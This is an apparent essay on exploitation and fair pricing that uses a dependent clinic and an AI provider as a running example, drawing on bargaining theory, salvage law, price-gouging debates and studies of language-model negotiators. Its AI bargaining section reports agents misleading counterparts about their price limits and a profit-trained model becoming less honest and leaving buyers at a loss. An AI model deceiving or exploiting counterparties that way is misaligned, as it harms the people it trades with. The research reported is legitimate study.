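The transactional surplus is the total that both sides gain from a deal compared with their outside options, which are the best each could do without it. The provider won't accept less than 40, its cost of supply. The clinic won't pay more than doing without the provider would cost. The surplus is the gap between these two limits, and any price within that gap benefits both sides.

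| | At first | Three years later |
|---|---|---|
| Least the provider would accept | 40 | 40 |
| Most the clinic would pay | 100 | 300 |
| Surplus | 60 | 260 |
| Price that splits the surplus evenly | 70 | 170 |
| Each side's gain from the deal | 30 | 130 |
| What the clinic keeps of the 400 after paying | 330 | 230 |

In both columns, the service is worth 400 and costs 40, so the clinic and the provider together come out 360 ahead. The surplus grew by 200 only because the clinic's outside option became 200 worse. The clinic now gains more than four times as much from the deal as it did at first, but it is 100 a year poorer than before.

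John Nash's bargaining solution, from 1950, gives the same two prices. It picks the terms that make the product of the two sides' gains as large as possible. If p is the price, c the provider's cost and d the clinic's cost of doing without the provider, the solution is to

maximise (p − c)(d − p), which gives p = (c + d) / 2

At first, a price of 70 gives 30 × 30 = 900, while 60 would give 20 × 40 = 800. Three years later, the old price of 70 gives 30 × 230 = 6,900, while 170 gives 130 × 130 = 16,900. Each increase of 1 in d raises the price by 0.5, so the provider collects half of whatever the clinic loses as its alternatives get worse.

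Nash showed that only this rule meets four conditions. It leaves no possible gain unclaimed, doesn't depend on the units in which we measure each side's benefit, treats people in identical positions alike, and gives the same answer if we remove options that nobody would have chosen. Brian Barry added that two parties would accept an arbitrator only if his rulings came close to Nash's solution, because otherwise one of them would do better by bargaining. These are good reasons to expect rational people to settle there, but none of them concerns how the two sides came to have their outside options.

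The rule can even give the needier side a worse price. The even split is based on the assumption that each side's benefit rises in proportion to money. If the clinic is so short of cash that its first savings matter most, and its benefit grows only with the square root of what it saves, the Nash price rises from 170 to about 213.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the problem with a traveller who has to sell her phone because a burglar has emptied her hotel room. Given time, she might get $1,000 for it, but she needs money now and would take $100. The only buyer she can find would pay up to $200. They agree on $150, which divides the gain equally but still seems unfair, because the burglary lowered the price she would accept.

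A fair deal also doesn't have to split the surplus equally. If a seller charges a hiker lost in the desert $1,000 for a bottle of water, and the hiker values his life at $1 million, the hiker gets 99.9% of the surplus. An even split would put the price at about $500,000, so by that standard the hiker is taking advantage of the seller.

### The competitive price

Alan Wertheimer compared the actual price with the price in a hypothetical competitive market where neither side could take special advantage of the other's ignorance or need. This comparison gives the right result in the desert case, because water is cheap wherever shops compete to sell it. It also fits Locke's case of a merchant who charges the captain of a ship in distress 5,000 pounds for an anchor that usually sells for 100.

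However, need doesn't always make a higher price unfair. Someone who has left her lunch at home will pay more than usual for a sandwich, and it is surely acceptable for the seller to profit from that. A competitive price can be very hard on buyers. Locke thought a merchant could rightly charge more for corn in Dunkirk during a famine than in Ostend, which had no famine, provided buyers could afford it. Wertheimer accepted that a price could be non-exploitative without being just, all things considered.

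If several firms could supply the clinic for 40 and it could switch freely between them, the price would fall towards 40. By Wertheimer's test, 170 is therefore exploitative, but so was 70, which the clinic could easily have refused. Since there is only one provider, we also have to decide what kind of competition to imagine. Firms might compete only for new customers, knowing that they could charge 170 once the customers' staff had gone. Such a firm would collect 1,190 in the last seven years of a ten-year deal and spend 400 over all ten, so it could pay a clinic about 263 a year for the first three years to sign up. In that market, 170 would be the normal price for a dependent customer. The real clinic instead paid 210 over those three years, so the ten-year deal fails Wertheimer's test more clearly than the price of 170 does on its own.

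### An earlier injustice

The political philosopher Hillel Steiner holds that a deal is exploitative when an earlier injustice lets one person gain more from it, and makes the other gain less, than they otherwise would have. The sale of the traveller's phone is a clear case. *Exploitation Takes Time* distinguishes this from robbery on the grounds that the victim doesn't own what the exploiter gains. The traveller had a right to the things the burglar took, but not to a better price from this buyer.

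Matt Zwolinski objects that exploitation doesn't need an earlier injustice. A traveller gets stranded in the desert through his own poor planning, and a passer-by demands everything he owns in exchange for rescue. The terms are outrageous even though nobody had wronged the traveller before. Zwolinski adds that profiting from an injustice isn't always exploitation, since a builder may charge his normal price to rebuild a house that an arsonist burned down.

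*The Paradox of Exploitation* (Ferguson 2013) narrows Steiner's view so that the builder's customer doesn't count as an exploiter. On this version, someone must have violated the victim's property rights, which weakened her bargaining position and got her worse terms. The customer pays the builder what anyone would pay, so her terms are no worse. The exploiter must also believe that these conditions hold. This would excuse a buyer who knew nothing of the burglary, but also a provider that let software set its prices and never looked into why its customers were dependent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ferguson's later work also counts people as exploiters if they ought to have believed that their gains wronged the other side.

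Steiner's account doesn't need a competitive market. If the provider forged notices to make the clinic's staff leave, the price without the forgery would have been 70, and the extra 100 a year is the exploitative gain. If the staff left because the service was good and they had little to do, a price of 170 isn't exploitative, even though the clinic is just as dependent.

One defence of that result is that people should bear the consequences of their own choices. If providers always had to spare customers the consequences of letting their staff go, clinics would have less reason to keep anyone trained. But Serena Olsaretti distinguishes between whether someone is responsible for her situation and how much she should have to bear as a result. A provider might be entitled to charge a careless clinic more than 70 without being entitled to charge the most the clinic could pay. This seems the best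 answer for the managers who foresaw the dependence, though it doesn't specify a price.

### Respect and need

Ruth Sample thinks exploiters fail to respect the value of the people they deal with. They may neglect what someone needs, take advantage of an injustice she has suffered, or trade in something that shouldn't be for sale. Sample's account best fits the case of an employer who notices that a worker can't feed her family and treats this as a chance to pay her less.

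But two very poor people can trade fairly even if neither can meet the other's needs, and a rich man can get an unfairly low price for his yacht even though he needs nothing. It is also hard to turn needs into prices, since nobody could say how much of an apple seller's living one apple should cover.

A clinic's patients have basic needs, even though the clinic itself does not. If paying an extra 100 a year means closing a ward, Sample has reason to call the price exploitative. If the clinic would otherwise have spent the money on new furniture, she would need to find some other failure of respect, such as the forged notices.

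### Excessive gains

Mikhail Valdman's *A Theory of Wrongful Exploitation* (2009) argues that the deepest wrong in exploitation is extracting excessive benefits from people who can't reasonably refuse. In an example from Malmqvist and Szigeti (2025), a café in the desert sells water to thirsty hikers for about what other customers pay, which is far less than the hikers would be willing to pay. The hikers are as vulnerable as the man who paid $1,000, but the café doesn't exploit them because its benefit isn't excessive.

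The other half of Valdman's definition, which requires that the victim could not reasonably refuse, is less secure. The shy customer who overpaid for his television could reasonably have walked away, so Valdman's account doesn't count the sale as wrongful exploitation, although the trader plainly took advantage of the man's shyness.

It is also unclear what counts as excessive. "Excessive" can't mean more than half the surplus, because the man who sold water for $1,000 got only a tiny share. If it means more than the competitive price, Valdman needs the same imaginary market as Wertheimer. The provider makes 130 on a cost of 40, which looks like a lot, but the clinic could refuse and still be 100 ahead. As with Olsaretti's definition of voluntariness, much depends on whether the clinic can find the 300.

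### Profiting from power

Vrousalis (2013), in *Exploitation, Vulnerability, and Social Domination*, defines exploitation as using someone's vulnerability, within a systematic relationship, to extract a net benefit from her, whereas the accounts so far treat it largely as a matter of unfair terms or earlier wrongs. He means vulnerability to another person. People stuck in a muddy pit are vulnerable to mudslides, but if someone above them has a rope and can choose whether to throw it, they are also vulnerable to him. Vrousalis thinks enriching oneself through such power is disrespectful and therefore a form of domination.

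His best example is a man in a pit who had decided not to buy cheap insurance against falling in. A passer-by could easily get him out but demands that he pay a million euros or sign a sweatshop contract. This is obviously exploitation, and no earlier injustice explains it.

Vrousalis also argues that the victim need not be desperate. Two people each own land that gives them a decent living without work. One has much better land and offers the other a job on it. The worker ends up slightly better off, while the owner does no work and gets far more. Vrousalis considers this exploitation although nothing forces the worker to accept.

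Richard Arneson objects that a sandwich seller uses his customers' hunger to make money, but that this seems wrong only if his price is unfair. Vrousalis (2016) replies that Arneson's own fairness-based view misses real cases and reduces exploitation to unfairness. Vrousalis can also deny that a customer with several sandwich shops nearby is vulnerable to any one of them. But that reply doesn't cover the desert café, whose customers have nowhere else to go and whose owner profits from them at an ordinary price.

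On this account the provider exploits the clinic at 170, because the clinic needs the service, has no other good source, and pays more as a result. We don't need a competitive price to see that. But the provider would still make 30 a year from a captive customer if it kept charging 70. Vrousalis could say that the provider isn't using the clinic's dependence at that price, since the clinic agreed to 70 when it was free to refuse. That reply is sensible, but it brings back a comparison between prices.

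The same comparison may be the most useful one where there is no competitive market. The old contract records the price the clinic accepted while it could still say no, which is roughly what the service would cost without the dependence. That price would need adjusting if the provider's costs changed, and it might be too generous to a clinic that had knowingly taken the risk of dependence.

*Exploitation's grounding problem* challenges all the accounts based on unfairness by arguing that valid consent overrides the wrong of an unfair division, so wrongful exploitation requires invalid consent. This goes further than the non-worseness claim, which is only that a deal both sides agree to and benefit from can't be worse than a permissible refusal to deal. If the argument is right, the clinic's managers have no complaint about the 170 as long as their consent was valid. But consent can make it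 permissible for the provider to take the 170 without making it fair to ask for so much. The law of salvage draws a similar distinction between an agreement and its price.

### Exploitation by a system of rules

Marx thought that capitalists exploit workers even if no employer cheats anyone. Workers own no means of production, so they must sell their labour power or starve, and their wages roughly cover what it costs to keep them alive. If a worker produces the value of her wages in the first six hours of a twelve-hour day, the employer keeps what she produces in the other six. Marx called this surplus value and divided it by wages to get the rate of exploitation, which here is 100%. Most economists have since abandoned the labour theory of value behind this calculation. G. A. Cohen argued that the charge of exploitation doesn't depend on that theory, because workers make the things that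 have value and capitalists take some of that value. But a state also takes some of what workers produce when it taxes them to support the sick, and few people would call that exploitation.

Later writers have proposed several ways in which exploitation can be structural. Gabriel Wollner's version concerns people whose position lets them maximise revenue only by taking unfair advantage of others. The competitive version of Vending-Bench, in which only the most profitable agents would keep operating, seems to put AI agents in something like that position. For the economist John Roemer, a group suffers capitalist exploitation if it would be better off leaving society and taking an equal share of all transferable property, and everyone else would then be worse off. He added that the others must also dominate the group, but admitted that he had no clear account of domination.

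The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cautions that a system can make people exploitable without itself gaining anything from them. Particular people or firms usually gain, though they may depend on one another to do so. In Vrousalis's example, three weak thugs could overpower a man only together. One of them demands the man's money, gets it because the other two are standing there, and runs off with all of it. Similarly, if five providers all charged 170, each would profit because the other four were no better. A rebate from one provider would then help the clinic less than a rule that made it easier to take its records elsewhere or rebuild its own staff.

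### Who gains when language models bargain

Some firms already let AI agents negotiate with their suppliers. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A seller whose goods cost 30 each to make bargained with a buyer who could resell them for 60 each. Only the buyer knew how strong demand was. They had up to ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a total payment.

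In the main experiment, 98.9% of negotiations ended in a deal. When a model bargained with a copy of itself, the buyer took on average 40% of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. A more capable model didn't always get more. Alibaba's flagship, Qwen3-Max, kept only 27% of the surplus when it sold to OpenAI's and Google's flagships.

The biggest influence on how the surplus was split was how much each side lost by waiting. The prompts told both agents how quickly each side's gains would shrink. In one setting, every extra round took 60% off the buyer's profit but only 10% off the seller's. These rates explained 90% of the differences in surplus shares that the design produced. A clinic whose contract runs out next month is somewhat like that buyer. But both sides always got nothing without a deal, so the experiment didn't test what happens when one side's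 outside option gets worse.

*LLM Agents for Bargaining with Utility-based Feedback* (Oh, Aghazada et al., 2025) tested how GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash bargain with one another over consumer goods. It compared markets where agents might use deceptive tactics with similar markets that had only one seller. Under monopoly, the share of negotiations that ended in a deal fell from 78.6% to 75.2% when one product was for sale, and from 89.2% to 80.4% when several were.

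The buyers' average score also fell, from 1.27 to 1.17 with one product and from 1.37 to 1.24 with several. This score combines the buyer's share of the surplus, how far it talked the seller down, and how closely its purchase matched what it wanted, so the fall doesn't measure how much surplus moved to the seller. With one product, however, GPT-4o mini's score barely changed, and it closed more deals under monopoly.

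Wertheimer also worried about one side knowing more than the other. Standard bargaining theory predicts that the better-informed side will take most of the surplus, but Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, found the opposite. Each model bargained with a copy of itself over cheap goods such as rice and soap, with 80 trials in each condition. Both agents named a price in each of up to six rounds and traded at the midpoint once the buyer's price reached the seller's. In some trials each agent knew the other's price limit, and in others one agent knew only the range containing that limit. The table gives the buyer's average share of the surplus, counting failed negotiations as zero.

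| Model | Both sides informed | Only the seller informed | Only the buyer informed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 70% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 69% | 35% |
| GPT-5.2 | 53% | 66% | 37% |
| GPT-5.5 | 50% | 59% | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 58% | 35% |

The uninformed agents did well partly because they didn't know how much they were asking for. In about two thirds of trials, they opened with a price that the other side could never have accepted. They then made concessions but still finished ahead. The informed agents made more moderate opening offers and conceded more. They often misled the other side about their limits, but this didn't get them a better price.

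Relying on this weakness would be risky. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, to maximise its own profit, it drove harder bargains and became less honest. In one version trained as a seller, the average price was above the buyer's limit, so the untrained buyer lost money by agreeing. But Qwen3-8B hadn't shown the odd advantage of ignorance before training, so it may not be a good guide to how larger models would change.

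People may not notice when an AI agent gets them a bad deal. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude models bought and sold real belongings for 69 employees, who couldn't step in once trading began. Anthropic ran four versions of the market, and in two of them it randomly gave some people the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 instead of Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more on average as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was $12. In different versions of the market, Opus sold a broken bicycle for $65 and Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. Yet on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, people rated Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06.

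## Charging the desperate for help

In *The Port Caledonia and The Anna* (1903), a tug master refused to pass a rope to a ship in danger unless he was promised £1,000. He got the promise because losing the ship would have cost far more. An English court later set it aside and awarded the tug £200. In the Court of Appeal case *Lloyds Bank Ltd v Bundy* (1974), Lord Denning cites the decision for the rule that a court enforces a salvage agreement unless it is "manifestly unfair and unjust", in which case the court decides what is fair.

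The tug master hadn't caused the danger. If he had steamed past, the owners would have been worse off, but they would have had no bargain to complain about. We need to explain how saving a ship for £1,000 can be open to an objection that leaving it in danger is not.

### How salvage courts set a price

Someone who saves a stranger's goods at sea, unasked, can claim a reward, though he normally couldn't for saving them from a burning house. Lennox-King, in *Laying the Mark to Port and Starboard*, explains that the right doesn't come from a contract. The rescuer, or salvor, must be a volunteer with no existing duty to help. Courts cover his expenses, pay him for his work and add a reward, but don't normally award more than the value of what he saved.

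The reward compensates salvors for risking their crews when they may earn nothing, and helps professional salvors keep tugs ready between accidents. Payment also affects which rescues they attempt. According to *International Convention on Salvage*, published by the IMO, the United Nations shipping agency, the older "no cure, no pay" rule gave a salvor nothing for towing a damaged tanker away from a vulnerable coast if he then lost the ship and its cargo. He had little reason to try when the chance of saving them was slim. The 1989 convention set out to correct this.

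Consent matters less in salvage law than in contract law. In a 1902 case, a French steamer got into trouble off the Bristol Channel. Her captain hired two tugs and refused a third, but one of the two wouldn't do the job without it, so the third joined in anyway. The court granted awards to all three, but kept the third tug's moderate because the captain had turned it away.

If the parties agree a price, the court considers both their bargaining positions and the sum. *The Rialto* (1891) held that unequal bargaining positions alone don't invalidate the agreement, since almost every ship that needs rescuing is in a weak position. The sum must also be exorbitant. This can be awkward for a salvor. In *Spreckels v. The Jessomene*, an American case of the same year, the ship's master had promised $12,000 after the tug's captain threatened to leave. The claimants stressed how close the ship had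 been to the rocks, presumably to justify the fee, but the court said that if their account was true, the master had agreed under compulsion and the promise wasn't binding.

Article 7 of the 1989 convention, which the *Merchant Shipping (Salvage and Pollution) Act 1994* reproduces, lets a court change a payment that is far too large or far too small for the services, so a salvor can use it too. Most salvors avoid the problem by using Lloyd's Open Form, a standard contract that leaves the price to arbitrators in London. The tug starts work at once, and the arbitrators settle the sum once the ship is safe and the salvor can no longer threaten to leave.

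Salvage awards can rise with the danger and the value of the ship, so salvors profit from other people's need, but they can't charge whatever a frightened captain would agree to.

### Unconscionable bargains on land

Denning wanted to extend the idea. In *Bundy*, he listed salvage with several other kinds of case in which courts release people from contracts, and suggested that "inequality of bargaining power" explained them all. But even he left it to Parliament to help a homeless man who agrees to a high rent to get somewhere to live. English courts didn't adopt his general principle, as the airline's victory over Times Travel shows.

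Canadian courts go further. To deliver food for UberEats in Ontario, David Heller had to accept a standard contract that he couldn't negotiate, according to the Supreme Court of Canada's *Case in Brief* (2020). The contract sent disputes to arbitration in the Netherlands, where starting a claim cost about US$14,500, most or all of what a full-time driver could earn in a year. The court held the arbitration clause invalid. Most of the judges found it unconscionable, meaning that one side had much weaker bargaining power and the resulting bargain was improvident, or unduly bad for that side. Justice Brown reached the same result because the clause denied Heller access to justice, and Justice Côté dissented.

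York University's *No "Rule of Uber"* (2020) reports that the majority held that inequality exists when a party can't adequately protect its interests in making the contract, and gave rescue at sea as a classic example. A commentary on ruleoflaw.ca adds that the stronger party needn't know about the weakness. On that view, a provider that lets software set its prices couldn't excuse itself by saying that no employee knew why a customer was paying so much.

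The clinic would have more trouble with the second requirement. It still gains from the deal at 170. That gain doesn't settle the matter, since a captain who promises £1,000 to save his ship also gains, but the clinic would have to show what a reasonable price was.

### The non-worseness claim

Alan Wertheimer set out the best-known defence of such bargains, though he rejected it himself. Laid out in steps, it runs:

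1. The seller may permissibly refuse to deal with the buyer.
2. The deal benefits the buyer, she consents to it, and it harms nobody else.
3. A deal that benefits the buyer with her consent, and harms nobody else, isn't morally worse than no deal.
4. If refusing is permissible, an act that isn't morally worse than refusing can't be seriously wrong.
5. So the deal isn't seriously wrong, even if its price is unfair.

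The third step is the non-worseness claim. Matt Zwolinski used it in 2008 to defend price gouging, charging much more than usual for necessities in an emergency. Suppose a storm cuts off a town's power and a man drives in to sell generators at three times the normal price. Almost everyone else in the country has done nothing for the town, and nobody calls them wicked. Zwolinski finds it puzzling that the one person who gave some help should be the one in the wrong. He also thinks it unfair to place an extra duty on the seller just because he has already done more than morality required.

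He added that high prices attract supply and affect who gets what is already there. The man with the generators wouldn't have made the drive for his usual margin. If hotel rooms stay cheap, a family may take two, but at double the price they might squeeze into one and leave the other for somebody else.

The argument about supply is strong where sellers have time to respond. It is weaker when a shopkeeper triples the price of water already on his shelves and no lorry can arrive until the roads open, although the hope of such profits might lead him to keep a larger stock. Salvage law follows the same reasoning about supply but doesn't let the salvor set his own price. Whether high prices allocate goods well depends on what people can afford. A rich household that wants a generator for its television may outbid a poor one that needs it to keep insulin cold. A limit of one per customer would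 also prevent hoarding, without favouring the rich.

### Duties to rescue and buyers who go without

Elizabeth Brake rejects the premise that the seller is free to refuse. In *Price Gouging and the Duty of Easy Rescue* (2021), she argues that people must help others in serious need when they can do so with little sacrifice, and that gougers violate this duty. A shopkeeper with plenty of water must not withhold it from someone who may die of thirst, so he can't treat selling it as a favour and charge extra. The same duty requires rescuing Wertheimer's drowning swimmer.

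Brake's argument fits the shopkeeper better than the man who brought the generators. Driving for a day into a disaster area isn't an easy rescue, so he had no duty to come, and the argument leaves him freer to charge for the trouble. Much the same applies to a tug operator whose crew is put at risk. The argument also covers only essentials, so the clinic's provider has no duty of rescue to violate unless losing the service would endanger patients.

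Jeremy Snyder's *What's the Matter with Price Gouging?* (2009) challenges the premise that the deal harms nobody else. After a disaster, water or fuel may be scarce. Snyder objects that when a seller supplies whoever pays most, poorer people lose access to things everyone needs, even though each buyer is glad of her purchase.

Zwolinski replied that we should compare gouging with the arrangements that would actually replace it. At the old price the water goes to whoever reaches the shop first, and people without a car or with small children may lose out that way too. If the low price keeps supplies away, people may have equal access but nothing to buy. This is a good argument against a law that only freezes prices. It is less convincing when the shopkeeper can ration what he has, or when a government pays suppliers the high price and shares out the goods. Snyder's objection also doesn't apply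 when nothing is scarce, and an AI provider can serve one more clinic without taking the service from another.

### Two meanings of "morally worse"

Faraci (2019), in *Wage Exploitation and the Nonworseness Claim*, argues that exploiting a worker can be wrong even if it is no worse than not hiring him. In his example, an owner hires a man for less than he needs for food and housing, though she could pay more and still make a profit. The man has no better option and accepts. Faraci thinks the owner acts wrongly, even though she had no obligation to hire anyone.

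"Morally worse" can describe an outcome or an act. If it describes outcomes, the non-worseness claim is plausible, because an underpaid worker may be in a better state than a destitute one. But that doesn't show that the owner acted permissibly. A surgeon who kills one patient to save five with the organs may bring about a better outcome, but most people still think the killing is wrong. If "morally worse" means "more wrong", the owner is assuming what had to be proved. Faraci adds that even someone who judges acts only by their outcomes could count unfairness as part of what makes an outcome bad. The argument works on its own only for people who think that only welfare and consent matter.

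He also answers the puzzle about extra duties. It would be bizarre if nobody had to give to charity but anyone who gave a little had to give ten per cent. The owner's extra duty, however, comes from producing something with the worker, not from having already shown some kindness. She keeps too much of what they produce, which is unfair. She had no such duty before they began because there was nothing to divide.

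Zwolinski and the economist Benjamin Powell suggested in 2012 that workers who accept such terms waive any claim to better ones. Faraci compares the worker to a creditor who is owed $100, is offered only $50, and takes it because she has no way to get the rest. She is still owed the other $50. The comparison shows that people can accept bad terms without waiving a claim to better ones, but it can't establish that the worker had a claim to higher pay in the first place, as the creditor plainly did to her $100.

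### Doing nothing and doing too little

Joe Horton's *The All or Nothing Problem* (2017) describes a case that doesn't involve money. Two children are about to be crushed under a collapsing building. A passer-by can save one or both of them, but either way he will lose his arms. He is permitted to do nothing, because the sacrifice is so great. Yet if he saves only one child when he could have saved both without further sacrifice, he does something seriously wrong. Saving one child surely has a better outcome than saving neither, so an act can be wrong even though it does more good than a permissible alternative.

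The case is a direct counterexample to the fourth premise if "morally worse" refers to outcomes. The gouger has a better defense in one respect, because charging less would lose him money, whereas saving the second child requires no further sacrifice. But he would still profit at a fair price, so he can't plead a sacrifice like the rescuer's loss of his arms.

If doing nothing is permissible and saving only one child is wrong, then, strangely, it seems that someone who won't save both should save neither. Benjamin Ferguson found a similar problem with unfair trade. He started with four claims that are attractive but can't all be true: an unfair deal is impermissible; a deal that benefits both sides by consent is better than none; every permissible act is better than every impermissible one; and people may usually decline to trade. If the unfair deal is wrong and declining is even worse, then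 declining must be wrong too.

Ferguson gave up part of the second claim. He held only that at least one of the available beneficial deals must be better than no deal, which allows this ranking:

fair deal > no deal > unfair deal

This explains why the wrong depends on whether the seller could have offered a fairer deal. But it also ranks leaving the ship to sink above saving it for £1,000, and the captain would disagree. Horton's own solution is more appealing. Doing nothing is permissible for someone who isn't willing to make the sacrifice, but anyone who is willing ought to save both children. Similarly, a tug master who would be content to do the job for £200 ought to do it for that price, and can't defend charging more by saying that he might have stayed in port.

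Faraci instead rejects Ferguson's third claim. Ferguson argued that a principle is inconsistent if it forbids what it is meant to promote. Faraci replies that this argument treats fairness as something to be maximised, when it may be a limit on how people treat one another.

### What outsiders should do

Even if the owner acts wrongly, it may be a mistake to stop her. Faraci calls this the Reasonable View and defends it by comparing each person's options. The owner can hire the man fairly, hire him unfairly or not hire him. Outsiders can leave the unfair deal alone, stop it, or force her to hire him fairly. Faraci assumes that nobody may force her to do something she is free not to do, so the outsiders can only choose between an unfair job and no job for the man, and he is better off with the job. Only the owner can give him a fair job without coercing anybody.

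Zwolinski's 2007 work on sweatshops is compatible with this. He wrote of a "large gulf" between calling sweatshops evil and banning or boycotting them. His later argument tries to show that the employer does nothing wrong, but he doesn't need that conclusion to oppose a ban.

But Faraci's conclusion depends heavily on his assumption that any interference would make the owner withdraw. Salvage courts can cut the price after the rescue, when the salvor can no longer withdraw his help. Future salvors will notice, so the awards have to be generous enough to keep them coming. If a court paid only for fuel and wages, the award might be fair to the captain who was rescued but discourage salvors from helping the next one.

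The clinic's case is harder for a court because the service is ongoing. If a judge cut the price to 70, the provider could decline to renew. It was content with that price at the start, so it might be bluffing if it threatened to leave, but the judge couldn't be sure, and the clinic would lose the service if the threat was real.

### The famine town and the distressed ship

Locke accepted famine prices for corn in Dunkirk but condemned charging a ship in distress £5,000 for an anchor. The corn merchant charges every buyer in the town the same price, whereas the captain with the spare anchor raises his because one buyer is desperate. Locke thought the captain should charge what he would charge a ship that wasn't in distress, including something for the risk of sailing on without a spare.

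Locke didn't think the market excused a merchant who takes so much from starving people that they have nothing left to live on. He thought such a merchant offends against charity, and is guilty of murder if any of them die because they can't afford food.

Many people are less tolerant of famine prices than Locke was. In 1986 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economists Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler published telephone surveys conducted in Canada. In one question, a hardware shop raises the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 on the morning after a snowstorm. Of 107 people, 82% called this unfair. A few years later, Robert Shiller and colleagues asked people in Moscow and New York whether it was fair for flower sellers to raise their prices on a holiday, and about two thirds in each city said no. This wasn't an exact replication, because the product and the occasion were different,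 but it suggests that the reaction isn't peculiar to Canadians or to capitalist countries.

Another question in the 1986 surveys is closer to Locke's ship, because the seller discovers that one particular customer can't easily leave and charges that customer more. A landlord learns that his tenant has taken a job very near the house and is therefore unlikely to move, so he raises the rent by $40 a month more than he had planned. 91% of respondents called this unfair, though the questions differ in too many ways for the gap between 82% and 91% to mean much.

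### When software can estimate need

A landlord might learn about one tenant's job by chance, but a firm with enough data could make a similar guess about every customer. Suppose the provider serves three clinics that would lose 100, 200 and 300 without it, and that each clinic must accept or refuse the price the provider names. Supplying each clinic costs the provider 40.

| | Best single price | A price for each clinic |
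|---|---|---|
| Clinic that could do without for 100 | Doesn't buy | Pays 99 |
| Clinic that could do without for 200 | Pays 199 | Pays 199 |
| Clinic that could do without for 300 | Pays 199 | Pays 299 |
| Provider's profit | 318 | 477 |
| The three clinics' total gain | 102 | 3 |

A provider that sets a single price can't charge the neediest clinic 299 without losing the one that would pay only 199, so the less dependent clinic unintentionally protects the more dependent one. That protection disappears once the provider can tell them apart. Each clinic is then like a lone ship in distress, dealing with a seller who knows how badly it needs help, rather than like the buyers in Dunkirk, who all face one price.

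Personal prices also do some good here. The first clinic used to spend 100 on work that the provider can do for 40, so selling to it saves 60 overall. The provider gets nearly all of that saving, plus almost everything the neediest clinic used to gain. If a second provider could serve these clinics equally well, neither could keep its prices so high, however much it knew about them.

Personalized pricing can help or hurt poor people, depending on whether the software estimates what they can afford or how badly they need the product. A student benefits if her low income gets her a cheaper train ticket. But a poor person with no alternative may be willing to spend a large share of her income, and software that sets prices by predicting what people will pay can charge her that much. In hiring, such predictions almost always hurt the poor. A worker with rent due tomorrow will accept a lower wage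 than a colleague with savings, so an employer who can estimate need will offer her less for the same shift.

### Evidence on prices and pay

In *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (2023), the economists Jean-Pierre Dubé and Sanjog Misra tested personal prices on business customers of the recruitment site ZipRecruiter. They used a randomised experiment to train software that predicted what each firm would pay. Personal prices raised expected profit by 19% over the best single price. More than 60% of customers were better off, but customers as a group lost. The experiment didn't distinguish firms that would pay more because they were desperate from those that would pay more because they were rich.

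Evidence from shops is less direct. In January 2025 staff at the US Federal Trade Commission reported that firms selling pricing tools could draw on a shopper's location, browsing and mouse movements. They used hypothetical examples and didn't measure how many shoppers had paid more as a result. In December 2025 Consumer Reports and two campaign groups published a test in which 437 volunteers looked up the same groceries on Instacart. About three quarters of the items had more than one price, and some prices differed by as much as 23%. Instacart said that the differences came from random tests, not personal data, and ended the tests that month. The volunteers' results prove that people saw different prices, but not that the prices depended on need.

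Claims about pay are similar. Reuben Binns and colleagues at Oxford analysed 1.5 million trips by 258 British Uber drivers. After Uber introduced variable pay in 2023, its median share of the fare rose from 25% to 29%, and on some trips it took more than half. These figures don't show whether Uber offered less to drivers who needed the money more. The legal scholar Veena Dubal has interviewed drivers who suspect that the app learns how little each of them will accept, which Uber denies. Critics have also alleged that staffing apps offer lower pay to nurses who are in debt. These allegations are plausible, because the firms would profit, but workers rarely see each other's offers and so can't easily test them.

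### Laws on gouging and personal prices

Most American states restrict price rises during an emergency. California, for example, generally forbids sellers to raise the price of essentials by more than 10% after officials declare an emergency. Such laws limit how far prices can rise above their recent level. They do not stop a seller, on an ordinary day, from charging one customer more than another because she cannot buy elsewhere.

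Laws on personal pricing often rely on disclosure. Since 2022, European Union rules have required traders to tell consumers when they used automated decision-making to personalise a price. New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act took effect in November 2025 and requires sellers to display a notice that an algorithm set the price using the customer's personal data. Neither notice has to state what other people pay, and both laws protect only consumers, so a clinic wouldn't receive one. For workers, the EU's directive on platform work obliges platforms to explain automated systems that affect earnings and forbids them from processing data on a worker's emotional or psychological state. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law.

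A notice helps a shopper who can try another shop. The captain of the drifting ship already knew why the rope cost £1,000, but had no other tug to hire. Locke's rule would help customers in that position more, because the seller would have to charge them what it charges customers who could easily leave. The seller might respond by raising the price for everyone. In the example of the three clinics, a single price would save the most dependent clinic 100 a year, but the least dependent one would go back to doing the work itself.

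## Whether a series of voluntary deals keeps the outcome legitimate

If the clinic became dependent without anyone doing wrong, it may seem to have no complaint about the outcome, since it agreed to both the first contract and the renewal. Robert Nozick defended the general principle that whatever arises from a just situation by just steps is itself just, however unequal it is. Rodgers and Rodgers (2017) note in *Wilt Chamberlain Redux* that he compared just transfers to valid inferences, which lead from truths only to other truths.

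### A million quarters

Nozick asked readers to start with whatever distribution of money they think just, perhaps an equal one. The basketball player Wilt Chamberlain then agrees to play for a team on condition that everyone who comes to a home game pays him 25 cents. Over a season a million fans do so, and he gains $250,000. Shares are no longer equal, but the fans paid willingly and with their own money. Anyone who calls the result unjust has to explain how these payments made a just distribution unjust.

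The argument runs:

1. The starting distribution is just.
2. Each transfer is just, because the people making it choose it freely.
3. A just distribution stays just after any number of just transfers.
4. So the final distribution is just.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* stresses that Nozick was looking for an internal problem in his opponents' theories. If justice entitles the fans to equal shares, it presumably also entitles them to spend those shares. A theory that then requires reversing the effects of their spending seems to undo the entitlement it started with. Hillel Steiner joked that such theories "create rights to interfere with the rights that they have created".

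### The starting point

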